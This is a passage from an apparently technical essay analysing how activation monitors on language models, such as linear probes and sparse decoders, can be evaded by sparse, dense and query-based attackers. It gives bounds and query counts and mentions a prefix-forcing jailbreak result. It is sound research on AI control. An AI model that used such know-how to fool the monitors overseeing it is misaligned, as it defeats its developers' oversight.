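These limits on capacity and leverage apply to the features taken together, so a single monitored feature could still have a direction perpendicular to all the others. Its capacity would then be 1, the dense attacker would get no amplification, and the sparse attacker would have no interference to exploit.

This would barely affect the other features, because their amplification factor would rise only from 15.625 to 15.627. If a developer protected a thousand features this way, perhaps because a property such as deceit involves many of them, the factor for the rest would rise to about 18. Such arrangements exist, because Scherlis and colleagues prove that for any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to d, some set of directions has those capacities.

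A single probe can also be protected against the sparse attacker when its direction is only nearly perpendicular to the others. If at most k other features are active and none exceeds 1 in absolute value, their interference is at most √(k(1/C_i − 1)). For k = 20, a capacity C_i of 0.988 keeps the interference below 0.5 whichever features are active. This bound does not depend on how crowded the rest of the layer is.

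Whether training would produce such a direction depends on what it rewards. Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a small model with independent features. The model must pass the feature values through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, then compute the sum of their squares, weighted by each feature's importance. Training allocates capacity where a little more would reduce the error most, so the least important features may get none, while the most important may each get a full dimension.

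Suppose one feature is V times as important as each of the others. In this model, that feature is certain to get its own dimension once V reaches (m − 1)/(d − 1), however sparse the features are. In the standing example, this threshold is about 244. The figure shouldn't be applied directly to a language model, because other small models behave differently. Scherlis and colleagues report that in Elhage and colleagues' model, with six features in three dimensions, a feature can share its dimension even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

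Still, the calculation suggests why ordinary training may not protect the features that monitors need. A language model learns to predict text, and requests for help with a cyberattack make up little of that text. A developer would probably have to add a term to the training objective, and one obvious choice is a penalty on the probe's squared reading on ordinary text that lacks the property. But this penalty would hardly affect overlaps with rare features, which an attacker could choose to exploit. If a feature is active on one input in a million and has an overlap of 0.5 with the probe, it adds only 0.00000025 to the average squared reading.

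Adversarial training could find such overlaps, because it searches for inputs that cause errors. But it may remove features instead of separating them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Thirty features were strong, with values up to 6, and seventy were weak, with values up to 0.2. The attack was dense, because it changed the feature values directly, by a total length of one tenth of the average input's length.

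At each of the four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two sparsest levels, a network with ordinary training kept all 100 features. If the stored features shared the dimensions equally, the amplification factor would fall from √(100/20), or 2.24, to √(30/20), or 1.22. The network became less overcomplete, but it still stored 30 features in 20 dimensions. The result may depend on the settings, because Elimadi chose a range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently caused more features to be dropped. Adversarial training might remove a monitored property from the layer entirely if the property has only a weak signal.

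### From feature values to text

Both attackers have so far set the feature values directly. The bounds don't establish which combinations of values an input attacker could produce with text.

One theorem suggests that the network itself rules out very few activations. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that, for almost all weight settings, a stack of standard blocks from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can produce any sequence of output vectors if the input vectors can be chosen freely. Applied to the blocks before a monitored layer, this means that each possible activation has input vectors that produce it, including the activations that a sparse or dense attacker would want.

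An attacker who can only use text does not have that freedom, because each token has a fixed input vector. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly cover attacks through prompts. The theorems also show only that a suitable input exists. That input may be hard to find, very large, or unlike any normal input.

For text, however, there is evidence that chosen inputs cannot produce every activation. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) study steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Possible prompts are countable, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. Under mild assumptions about the weights, Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely matches none of these points.

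In tests on three small language models, a search that tried every token at each position recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. When the search took the nearest token at each position instead, it mostly returned the original prompt, which produced normal behaviour.

This theorem doesn't protect a monitor enough, because an attacker can evade the monitor with any activation on the wrong side of a threshold and doesn't have to match a particular activation exactly. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close ordinary prompts can come to steered activations. They also found that text can achieve the same result as steering through different activations. When they put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a request, one model became more willing to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered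 ones.

Some defences work much better against text than against direct changes to activations. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that had received adversarial training on its activations. Forcing the answer to begin with the word "Here" made the ordinary version comply with harmful requests 93 percent of the time, but never worked on the adversarially trained one. Steering the trained model's activations still succeeded 91 percent of the time. A model that can be steered is therefore not necessarily vulnerable to a given text attack, but the failure of one simple attack is weak evidence of what the best prompt could do.

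There are also plenty of possible prompts. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens, slightly more than the number of ways to choose 20 features from a million. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but an attacker may be willing to use them.

The attacker also has some room for error. If the directions are random, 20 features chosen at random from the best-aligned tenth of the million usually add up to more than 0.5, with an average of about 0.55. If the prompt also switches on 50 random unwanted features at full strength, they would typically change the reading by only about 0.11, and they would be as likely to help the attacker as to hurt.

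Real directions are not random, however. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. The features most closely aligned with a cyberattack probe may therefore be other hacking features, which are hard to activate without writing a prompt that the probe should flag. To hide a real request, an attacker instead has to activate features that overlap negatively with the probe, in a prompt that still gets a useful answer.

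## What a more powerful decoder can recover

In the running example, an attacker who switches on the 20 features most aligned with a linear probe can push the probe's reading to about 1.35, even though the feature it monitors is off. A sparse decoder searches for the few active features that best explain the activation, so it could identify the attacker's 20 features and show that the monitored one is not among them. Such a decoder needs far fewer dimensions than linear probes do, but it requires the feature directions and helps little against an attacker who shifts every feature slightly.

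### Searching for the active features

When m exceeds d, many lists of feature values fit the same activation, because there are nonzero lists v with Av = 0, and adding one of them to z leaves h = Az unchanged. The solutions of Av = 0 form the null space of A, which has at least 995,904 dimensions in the standing example. A decoder can therefore single out the true z only by using the fact that few features are active.

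The obvious method is to choose the list with the fewest nonzero values. *Compressed Sensing and Best k-Term Approximation* (Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore, 2009) shows that this recovers every z with at most k active features if and only if the null space contains no nonzero list with 2k or fewer nonzero values. If two different lists with at most k active features gave the same activation, their difference would be such a list.

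Any 4,097 directions in 4,096 dimensions are linearly dependent, so no arrangement can meet this condition for more than 2,048 active features. Cohen and colleagues describe an arrangement that reaches this limit, where feature j has the direction (1, x_j, x_j², …) and each feature has a different positive number x_j. By this standard, 20 active features need only 40 dimensions. With many features, though, some of these directions are so close to linearly dependent that a tiny error in the activation can change the answer completely.

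The search also takes far too long, since there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of 20 features to try. Basis pursuit replaces the number of nonzero values with the sum of their absolute values:

minimise |z_1| + … + |z_m| subject to Az = h.

This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Donoho's *Compressed Sensing* (2006) shows that, for suitable matrices, a width proportional to k log m lets this program approximate the k most important values well.

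Basis pursuit can fail when the directions are badly placed. Suppose three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Adding the same number to all three feature values then leaves the activation unchanged. If the true values are (1, 2, 0), subtracting 1 from each gives (0, 1, −1), which produces the same activation but has a smaller sum of absolute values, 2 instead of 3. Basis pursuit therefore returns the wrong values. It returns the right ones if the designer also requires every value to be nonnegative.

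The restricted isometry property rules out such failures. Moeller, Neumayer and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional sparse recovery from function samples*, define it as follows. A matrix A has the property of order n, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every list v with at most n nonzero values, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. In other words, A roughly preserves the length of every sparse list. For recovering k features the relevant order is 2k, because the difference between two lists with k active features has up to 2k nonzero values. If A preserves the length of that difference, the two lists cannot produce the same activation, or even nearly the same one.

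Vompa gives δ < √2 − 1, about 0.41, at order 2k as a sufficient condition for basis pursuit to work. The guarantee is uniform, so it covers the sparse attacker. Shi and colleagues put the required width at

d = O(k log(m/k)),

which suitable random matrices achieve. Linear probes need a width that grows almost as k².

### Twenty features in 4,096 dimensions

For k = 20 and m = one million features, k ln(m/k) is about 216. The required width is this number times a constant that the formula leaves out. A constant of two or three would put the width in the hundreds, and 4,096 dimensions are enough if the constant is below about 19.

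A direct calculation gives a more cautious figure for directions with independent Gaussian entries, scaled so that their lengths are close to one. For any one set of 40 features, a standard bound gives a probability of at most exp(−dt²/2) that A shrinks some list of values on those features to less than 1 − √(40/d) − t of its length. There are about 10¹⁹² ways to choose 40 features from a million, so limiting the total chance of failure to 1 percent requires t to be about 0.47 when d is 4,096. With 99 percent probability, then, A preserves at least 43 percent of the length of every list with at most 40 nonzero values.

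| Requirement for 20 active features among a million | Width |
|---|---|
| Exact recovery by some decoder, with no noise at all | 40 |
| k ln(m/k), before any constant | 216 |
| Search over all sets, random directions, some tolerance of noise | about 1,300 |
| Linear probes, random directions, errors below 0.5 | about 88,000 |

If each feature is either off (0) or on (1), the feature vectors for two different active sets are at least 1 apart. In this random layer, their activations are therefore at least 0.43 apart. A decoder that picks the set whose activation is nearest to h will pick the right one, even if noise has moved the activation by 0.2. An attacker who can only choose which 20 features are active therefore cannot defeat this decoder.

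This decoder is only theoretical, because it would have to try every set. The calculation is also too crude to show that basis pursuit works at this width. It allows A to stretch some lists to 1.57 times their length, but the guarantee for basis pursuit requires much tighter limits on how much A can change a list's length.

### Noise and small leftover features

Real activations contain noise, and features outside the top k may be slightly active. Moeller and colleagues give a bound that covers both, for a relative of basis pursuit called the square-root lasso. It minimises the sum of absolute values plus a multiple of ‖Az − h‖, so it need not explain the activation exactly. If A has the restricted isometry property of order 2k with δ below 1/3, the estimate ẑ satisfies

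‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ β(s/√k + ‖Az − h‖).

Here s is the sum of the absolute values of all features outside the k largest, and β depends only on δ. The method does not require the noise level as an input, which matters when an attacker sets it. Bourrier, Davies and colleagues (2018) prove more generally, in *Fundamental performance limits for ideal decoders in high-dimensional linear inverse problems*, that if suitable decoders exist for every known noise level, then a single decoder exists that works without being given the level, with somewhat larger constants.

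The leftover term gives little protection against a dense attacker. The shift of length 0.032 from the previous section, spread evenly over a million features, adds up to s = 32. The bound then allows an error of about 7β, which is too loose to be useful for a feature whose full strength is 1.

A designer can count the leftover features as noise instead. Foucart's survey *Flavors of Compressive Sensing* explains that a decoder that tolerates measurement errors also tolerates imperfect sparsity, because the activation from the leftover features can be treated as another measurement error. With capacity shared equally, the attacker's shift of 0.032 can move the activation by 0.5, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.5β.

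Some amplification of noise is unavoidable. Bourrier and colleagues prove that if any decoder keeps its error within a fixed multiple of the noise, then A must satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property on differences of sparse lists, with a matching constant. In the random layer, when features can take any strength, the search over all sets can multiply an error in the activation by up to 2/0.43, or about 4.6. Keeping the error in a feature below 0.5 therefore requires that the activation move by no more than about 0.11. The same movement would change the output of a linear probe of length one by at most 0.11. The sparse decoder resists chosen sets of features much better than the linear probe does, but its worst-case response to a small arbitrary movement can be larger.

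These guarantees rest on three assumptions. The first is that the decoder knows A. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate the feature directions from activations. Shi and colleagues point out that accurate reconstruction alone does not show that an estimated dictionary contains the right directions, since different dictionaries can explain the same data.

The input must also be sparse. If an attacker activates 200 features at full strength and the decoder allows for only 20, s is 180 and the bound is useless. The designer can allow for 200, but that raises k ln(m/k) to about 1,700, so the constant matters much more in a layer of 4,096 dimensions.

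Finally, A must have the restricted isometry property. Checking this directly in the standing example would mean examining about 10¹⁹² sets of 40 directions, but one necessary condition is easy to check. If two directions of length one overlap by more than δ, the difference between them is too short, and the property fails. For δ = 1/3, a single pair of features with an overlap of 0.4 voids the guarantee. Features such as "Christmas" and "December" could easily overlap that much. The decoder may still work on most inputs, but it could confuse those two features when there is noise. Shi and colleagues add that random directions are only one way to obtain the property, so a trained dictionary might have it too, though this would need to be checked.

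### A limit for every decoder

A guarantee against the dense attacker would have to measure leftover features by their total length instead of their sum. It would take the form

‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ C‖z_rest‖ for every z,

where z_rest is z with its k largest entries set to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that no decoder can achieve this, even for k = 1, unless m ≤ C²d. The constant C must therefore be at least √(m/d), which is 15.6 in the standing example. The theorem allows the decoder unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of A.

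The proof uses lists in the null space that are concentrated on one feature. Start with the list in which only feature j is on, and project it onto the null space. The squared lengths of all m such projections add up to the dimension of the null space, which is at least m − d. Their average is therefore at least 1 − d/m, or 0.9959. For a feature with this average value, scale the projection so that its entry for feature j is 1. All its other entries together then have a length of only 0.064. Since A maps the whole list to zero, those other entries, with their signs reversed, form a list u that produces exactly the same activation as feature j does on its own:

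Au = a_j, with u_j = 0 and ‖u‖ ≈ 0.064.

A decoder that correctly reports feature j when it is on must also report it for u, where j is off. Leftover features with a length of 0.064 therefore produce an error with a length of about 1, an amplification of 15.6. This is consistent with the guarantee in terms of sums, because if u is spread over a million features, its entries can add up to as much as 64, which is a large disturbance by that measure.

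When no other features are active, an attacker needs a change of only u/2 to fool a monitor. The activation is a_j/2 both when feature j is on and the attacker subtracts u/2, and when feature j is off and the attacker adds u/2. Any monitor must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Each change has a length of 0.032, the same length that moves the best linear probe for such a feature by 0.5. A more powerful decoder therefore gives no extra protection against the dense attacker in this setting.

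The limit depends on which feature the monitor reads. A feature's leverage, h, measures how independent its direction is of the others. The squared length of the projection is 1 − h, and the length of u is √(h/(1 − h)).

| Leverage of the monitored feature | Length of u | Amplification that no decoder can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (the average) | 0.064 | 15.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
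| 1 | no such u exists | none |

Bourrier and colleagues extend the theory to decoders that estimate only part of z, such as one feature. The condition then concerns how much of a null-space list falls on that part. A monitor for a feature with a leverage of 0.5 is therefore not subject to the factor of 15.6 that applies to a decoder for all million features.

Knowing more about which features occur together doesn't remove the limit for the whole list, even though real text uses only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Bourrier and colleagues prove that the bound of √(m/d) holds as long as the permitted combinations include the empty list and each feature on its own. More generally, it is enough that the differences between permitted lists include a full set of perpendicular differences of length one.

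The limit restricts how well a decoder can avoid amplifying small changes, but it does not prevent detection when the changes are even smaller or are not aimed at the monitor. Cohen and colleagues show that if the directions are random and chosen independently of z, a width of order k log(m/d) gives a constant not much above 3, with high probability. Random leftovers with a length of 0.032 typically move the activation by about 0.032, while the attacker's carefully chosen leftovers move it by 0.5.

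### Flagging tampered activations

A monitor could also raise an alarm when an activation looks tampered with, instead of classifying it. Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that there is a limit to how much easier this is than classifying correctly, because a detector that is robust to changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2.

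Suppose an attacker has moved a clean input x by at most ε/2, giving x′. The classifier searches for any point within ε/2 of x′ that the detector accepts, and returns the original system's label for that point. At least one such point exists, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts clean inputs. Any point the search finds is at most ε from x, and the detector is robust at that distance, so the returned label must be correct.

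The reduction does not account for the computation this search requires, which covers every point in a region with thousands of dimensions. A detector may therefore be practical when the corresponding classifier is not. But if no classifier can withstand changes of size ε/2, even with unlimited computation, then no detector can withstand changes of size ε.

In the standing example, for a feature with average leverage, a change of length 0.032 can produce the activation a_j/2 whether the feature was off or on, so no classifier can label that activation correctly in both cases. If features are normally either off or on, a detector could flag a_j/2 as suspicious. But adding all of u, which has length 0.064, when the feature is off produces a_j, which the detector has to accept because feature j produces the same activation when it is on. Flagging suspicious activations can therefore at most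 double the length of the attack that a monitor withstands. If features often take half their full strength, a_j/2 is also a normal activation and the detector doesn't help.

### When the model loses the distinction too

Limits on decoding arguably matter less for a monitor than they seem to. The later layers of a network receive the same activations as the monitor. If two inputs produce identical activations at every token of a given layer, all later layers perform the same calculation for both, and the model gives the same probabilities for the next token. The rest of the model therefore cannot act on a distinction that no decoder can recover.

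An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack cannot completely erase the request from the activations, because the model needs that information to answer. In principle, a monitor could run a copy of the remaining layers to compute the answer the model is about to give. The copy would amplify even a slight trace of the request exactly as the model does. Vompa notes that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoding, so later layers may be able to use features that a linear probe misses.

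The argument is correct only for predictions of the model's immediate behaviour. An operator may also care about a fact that the model does not use. Suppose a model gives the same instructions to someone testing their own system as to someone breaking into another person's. It does not need to distinguish the two requests, and a later layer may discard the difference. Predicting the answer would not help the operator tell the two users apart. Similarly, a monitor for deception is supposed to detect whether the model represents a statement as false, and predicting that the model will make the statement does not reveal this.

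A monitor also usually has access to less information than the later layers do. Attention lets those layers combine information from every token, while a probe may read only one token or an average across tokens. A detail missing from one middle layer can also return from elsewhere in the network. After the model produces its first token, its early layers process that token together with what they stored about the prompt, so the detail can affect the second token even though it could not affect the first.

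Running the model's remaining layers as a decoder also gives up the main advantage of probes, which is that they need little computation. If the monitor reads a layer halfway through the network, running the rest takes about half as much computation as processing the prompt from the start, and longer predictions take more. The model will run those layers anyway, so a monitor that reads the model's answer could often replace one that copies the layers. Something must still judge whether that answer is harmful, and an attacker can try to fool the judge.

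The argument also doesn't show how to find a good monitor other than by copying the model. Even if the information is present and the model uses it, a monitor may not learn to read it. The later layers learned to read the activations by training on an enormous amount of text, whereas a probe may have only a few thousand labelled examples. A flexible monitor trained on so few examples can learn accidental patterns that an attacker can exploit.

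### Sparse decoders in practice

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for estimating feature directions in language models. Most of them multiply an activation by a matrix once to get a reading for each feature, then either clip negative readings to zero or keep only the largest few, without searching for the best explanation of the activation. Vompa therefore places standard SAEs in the same regime as linear probes. Clipping doesn't help because it never reverses the order of two readings. Keeping only the largest readings compares features with one another but doesn't correct the readings for interference.

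Iterative SAEs do make such corrections. MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit, finds the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. Vompa's IHT-SAE starts with a standard SAE's estimate, adjusts all the feature values to reduce the difference between the reconstruction and the activation, keeps the k largest values, and repeats. A monitor built on either could remove interference from strong features before detecting weaker ones.

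Vompa compared these methods on CLIP, an image model, and Qwen3-4B, a language model. Every SAE had four times as many features as the layer had dimensions and could use up to 32 of them at once. One test measured how much of the variation in the activations each SAE reproduced. The other replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction error, or loss, increased.

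| Method | CLIP: variation explained | CLIP: increase in loss | Qwen3-4B: increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 iterations | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 iterations | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Both iterative methods helped on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit reduced the increase in loss by more than half, but IHT-SAE increased the loss more with 8 or 16 iterations than with one step. Vompa attributes the difference to the language model's feature values, a few of which are far larger than the rest. Matching pursuit removes these before they can distort the smaller ones. All the methods explained about 99.9 percent of the variation in Qwen3-4B's activations, so this measure barely distinguished between them.

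The better results take more computation. Each iteration of IHT-SAE takes about as much as a standard SAE, and 32 iterations of matching pursuit take as much as 16 iterations of IHT-SAE. Matching pursuit also works best when the number of steps equals the number of active features, and an attacker may be able to change how many features are active. The experiments show that iterative decoding can recover more of an activation, but they included no attacker, so they don't show that it makes a monitor more robust.

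Greedy methods can also have uniform guarantees, under demanding conditions. Moeller and colleagues prove the same kind of stability bound for orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates the values of all the chosen features after each step. For k active features, the proof allows up to 24k steps and requires the restricted isometry property of order 26k with δ below 1/13. With 20 active features, that means up to 480 steps and a condition on every set of 520 directions.

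A certificate for an individual input can be easier to obtain, because it needs to cover only small changes to that input. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) derives one for a classifier that computes a sparse list of feature values, using a penalty on the sum of their absolute values, and then takes a weighted sum of that list. The certificate depends on the encoder gap, which measures how far the features outside a small set are from becoming nonzero. If an attacker's change is small compared with the gap, those features stay at zero.

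Within that range, a change of length η to the activation moves the list of feature values by at most η/√(1 − δ), where δ is the restricted isometry constant for sets of that size. If a monitor reads one feature with a margin of 0.5 and δ = 1/3, no change of length 0.4 can alter its decision, provided the gap is large enough. The sparse attacker makes much larger changes, so only a guarantee that covers every sparse input can protect against that attack.

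## Theorems on attackers who learn from repeated queries

Unlike the sparse and dense attackers, someone who types requests into a chatbot does not know the feature directions, but they can try many requests and note which ones the monitor blocks. Theorems about linear sketches, a tool for compressing data, show how much an attacker can learn from such answers. When a fixed matrix compresses the data to 4,096 numbers, an attacker may need from a few thousand to about 17 million queries, depending mainly on how precise the answers are.

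### Estimating a length from a sketch

A linear sketch turns a vector z of m numbers into a vector Az of d numbers, where d is less than m and A is a fixed d-by-m matrix. A program called the responder then estimates some property of z, usually its length ‖z‖, from Az alone. An internet provider might use a sketch to watch for unusual traffic without storing all the data.

Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe one of the simplest examples, the AMS sketch. Its matrix has a single row s of m random signs, each +1 or −1, and the responder uses ⟨s, z⟩² as its estimate of ‖z‖². Averaged over all choices of signs, this estimate equals ‖z‖². But if every entry of z equals the corresponding sign in s, then ⟨s, z⟩ = m, and the estimate is m² when the true value is m, so with a million entries it is a million times too high.

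Using more rows makes such failures very rare. If A has 4,096 rows of independent Gaussian entries, a standard bound shows that, for any z chosen without knowledge of A, the sketch has a probability below 10⁻⁸⁴ of misjudging ‖z‖² by more than 50 percent. Even for 10⁸⁰ vectors fixed in advance, the sketch would almost certainly estimate every squared norm to within 50 percent. This guarantee no longer holds once an attacker uses earlier answers to choose the next vector, because those answers depend on A.

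### How answers reveal the matrix

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2018; first published in 2013) proved that no linear sketch can withstand a long enough series of such queries. The responder only has to output 0 if ‖z‖ is at most 1 and 1 if ‖z‖ is at least B, and it may output either for lengths in between. The attacker can submit any vector of real numbers and sees each output, but never sees A or Az. With high probability, the attack finds a distribution of inputs on which the responder makes errors at a constant rate. The number of queries is polynomial in d and B.

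The responder may use unlimited computing power and random numbers. It may change its rule between rounds of queries but not within a round, and the matrix must stay the same. The theorem applies even when the representation is only modestly overcomplete. For d = 4,096 and B = 8, about a thousand more features than dimensions are enough.

The proof relies on the responder having no information about z beyond its projection onto the row space of A, the d-dimensional space that the rows span. An attacker who knew this space could submit either the zero vector or a long vector perpendicular to it. The matrix maps both to zero, so the responder must give the same answer to both.

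To learn the row space, the attacker starts with random Gaussian vectors. The responder can estimate their lengths only from the lengths of their projections, so to be usually right, it must output 1 more often when the projection is long. The inputs that receive a 1 are therefore slightly more aligned with the row space than the rest. For B = 8, the average squared length of their projections is guaranteed to exceed the overall average, which is at least 4,096, by only about 0.03. But with enough of these inputs, the attacker can compute one direction that lies almost entirely in the row space.

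The attacker then repeats the process with inputs perpendicular to that direction, which leaves the responder with one fewer useful dimension each round. After at most d rounds, Az carries almost no information about the inputs and the responder has to guess. The responder could avoid revealing anything about the matrix by giving answers unrelated to Az, but those answers would be no better than guesses from the start.

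The attack in the proof uses a polynomial number of queries, but that number is at least on the order of d¹¹ for each setting it tries, which is more than 10³⁹ for d = 4,096. The theorem shows that no sketch can be secure against every efficient attacker as the dimensions grow, but it gives no realistic estimate of how many queries an attack on a layer of that size would take.

With random directions chosen independently of z, a sparse decoder can meet the guarantee ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ C‖z_rest‖ from the previous section for a C of about 3. Hardt and Woodruff also prove that this guarantee fails under repeated queries when d is much smaller than m/C². An attacker who sees the decoder's estimates can use a polynomial number of queries to find an input that violates it. For C = 3, m/C² is about 111,000, far above d = 4,096.

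Their proof lets the inputs and the matrix contain arbitrary real numbers, whereas computers work with limited precision. It also uses the fact that Gaussian vectors have the same distribution in every direction, which is no longer true after rounding. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for matrices and inputs made of integers of limited size. The limit on the matrix is necessary because entries with enough digits could encode an entire integer input in the sketch. Its attack needs a number of queries polynomial in d and log m, so rounding does not protect the sketch.

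### From about d queries to about d²

According to Woodruff and Zhou, about d queries are necessary and sufficient for an attack to succeed against responders that estimate ‖z‖ from the length of the sketch alone. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer, 2025) lists earlier attacks of about this size on the standard estimators for three common sketches. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is about 4,000 queries for d = 4,096, whereas the Gaussian sketch could handle 10⁸⁰ queries fixed in advance.

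More careful responders can withstand more queries, but *The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) came close to ruling out any that could withstand far more than d². It presents an attack that uses about d² queries and works against any matrix and any responder, including one designed with knowledge of the attack. The attack can send all its queries in one batch because it uses the answers only to construct a final vector.

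The theorem guarantees only that either a constant fraction of the answers are wrong or the final vector defeats the best possible estimator for the attack's distribution of queries. In the second case, a responder that uses a different estimator might still judge the final vector correctly. The theorem also requires m to be at least of order d², or about 17 million, while the standing example has only a million features. But in experiments, the attack worked with m only two to five times d.

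Cohen and Stemmer (2026) removed both limitations in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*. Their responder has unlimited computing power and memory. It is given A, the attack, all past queries and the distribution from which the attacker will draw the next query. It can change its rule after every answer. Its only restriction is that it must answer from the sketch of the current input, without direct access to the input itself.

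For a target relative error ε of at most 1, the attack needs on the order of

d + ε²d²

queries, apart from a logarithmic factor. It works for every matrix with m > 40d, which means more than 163,840 features when d = 4,096. With probability at least 0.9, it produces a run of queries in which close to half the answers have a relative error of order ε. No attack could do much better when the answers are yes or no, because a responder that tosses a coin is right half the time.

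Each query in the attack gives one randomly chosen feature a value near 1 and adds Gaussian noise to many others. The length of the noise stays nearly constant, so ‖z‖ depends almost entirely on the chosen feature's value. The responder therefore has to work out from Az whether that value is above or below a threshold.

Its difficulty comes from noise that A maps onto the chosen feature's direction. The previous section gave an extreme example, a list u that has feature j off but produces the same activation as feature j. If the responder's answers are accurate, they correlate slightly with this component of the noise. The attacker uses the correlation to change how the noise is distributed among the features. Either the responder makes errors along the way, or the noise eventually prevents any rule from distinguishing high values from low ones. An attacker can therefore use answers alone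 to move towards the same weakness that the dense attacker computes from A.

### Randomised answers as a defence

A responder can withstand about d² queries if its answers reveal little about the matrix. The simplest precaution is to divide the sketch into small independent sketches and use a new one for each query, which protects a number of answers roughly proportional to d. Cohen and Stemmer describe defences that reuse the small sketches, either by combining their estimates into a median with added randomness or by using only a random sample of them for each answer. Each answer then depends little on any one small sketch, and the number of safe queries grows with the square of the number of small sketches.

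These defences assume a suitable random matrix, such as a Gaussian one, that the attacker cannot see. The responder needs fresh random numbers for each answer but no memory of earlier queries. Each small sketch needs about 1/ε² rows to be accurate, so the defences can withstand about ε⁴d² queries. The table compares this with the attack for d = 4,096, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target relative error ε | Queries that suffice for the attack, ε²d² | Queries that the defence withstands, ε⁴d² |
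|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 million | 17 million |
| 0.5 | 4.2 million | 1.0 million |
| 0.1 | 168,000 | 1,700 |
| 1/64 | 4,096 | 1 |

Attackers need far fewer queries to exploit precise answers than rough ones. The gap between the last two columns may reflect the defences rather than real uncertainty about the attack. Cohen and Stemmer prove that a responder with memory can withstand about ε²d² queries if d is large enough compared with 1/ε⁴. They leave open whether a responder without memory can do as well when it does not know the distribution of the queries.

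Randomness also makes answers on ordinary inputs less accurate. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this by adding noise to estimates from sketches with 100, 250 and 1,000 rows. With 1,000 rows, noise of standard deviation 0.4 raises the typical error on these inputs from about 0.03 to 0.4. Estimators with little or no noise were more accurate at first, but their errors grew faster as the attack continued. The error grew roughly as the square root of the number of queries, and more slowly in larger sketches.

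Restricting the queries can help further. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* studies sketches that estimate how many different items a dataset contains. For these sketches, a responder can answer more than d² queries in total if no item appears in too many of them.

### How far the analogy with monitors goes

If h = Az holds, a monitor is much like a responder. A fixed matrix compresses the feature values, the monitor computes its answer from the compressed values, and accurate answers can reveal something about the matrix. Many monitors also perform the task used in Cohen and Stemmer's proof, which is to decide whether one feature exceeds a threshold.

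Cohen and Stemmer discuss a predictor that someone keeps refitting to the latest inputs while the compression stays the same. An idealised predictor of this kind fails after about d + ε²d² queries, with no extra logarithmic factor. The attack still works if the predictor rounds its outputs or adds noise to them. Retraining a monitor's probe without changing the underlying model is a similar defence, so it may not be enough.

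However, none of these papers proves a query bound for a monitor on a language model. Ahmadian and colleagues only ask whether a similar accumulation of small, aligned changes might contribute to adversarial examples in image classifiers. Several of the theorems' assumptions also fit monitors poorly.

A sketch that estimates length has to be accurate on all vectors, so the attacker can target any feature. Cohen and Stemmer's attack chooses one at random, and a random feature almost always has low leverage. But a monitor may need to read only one feature. If that feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, noise in the other features cannot produce the same activation, and the proof does not apply to it.

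The attacks also require control over a great many feature values at once, which someone who can only write prompts does not have. In the running example, Cohen and Stemmer's attack adds noise to 163,840 features. The requirement remains when the vector's entries must be integers, because the attacker still chooses every entry.

Inputs with few active features may reveal nothing about the matrix. If the directions are in general position, an ideal sparse decoder can recover such inputs exactly, and Ahmadian and colleagues note that these correct answers contain no information about the matrix. A linear probe lacks this protection because its readings contain interference.

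The theorems assume that the attacker gets an answer to every query. A monitor that blocks requests reveals a yes or no each time, which is enough for these attacks. But a monitor that silently refers suspicious conversations to a human reviewer may give no answer. An operator can also hide the exact score, randomise decisions near the threshold, or limit the number of requests. At one query per second, 17 million queries would take 194 days, while 4,096 would take a little over an hour. An attacker with many accounts could shorten either time, and the missing constants could lengthen it considerably.

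Retraining the model could help more than retraining the probe, because it can change the matrix. Cohen and Stemmer suggest replacing the compression periodically so that what an attacker has learned becomes less useful. How well this would work for a language model depends on how far the feature directions move, and light fine-tuning might leave most of them in place.

The figure of 17 million is also not a safety margin for existing monitors, because responders reach it only with answers designed to conceal the matrix. An ordinary probe instead applies the same weights and threshold to every input.

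## Experiments on toy models

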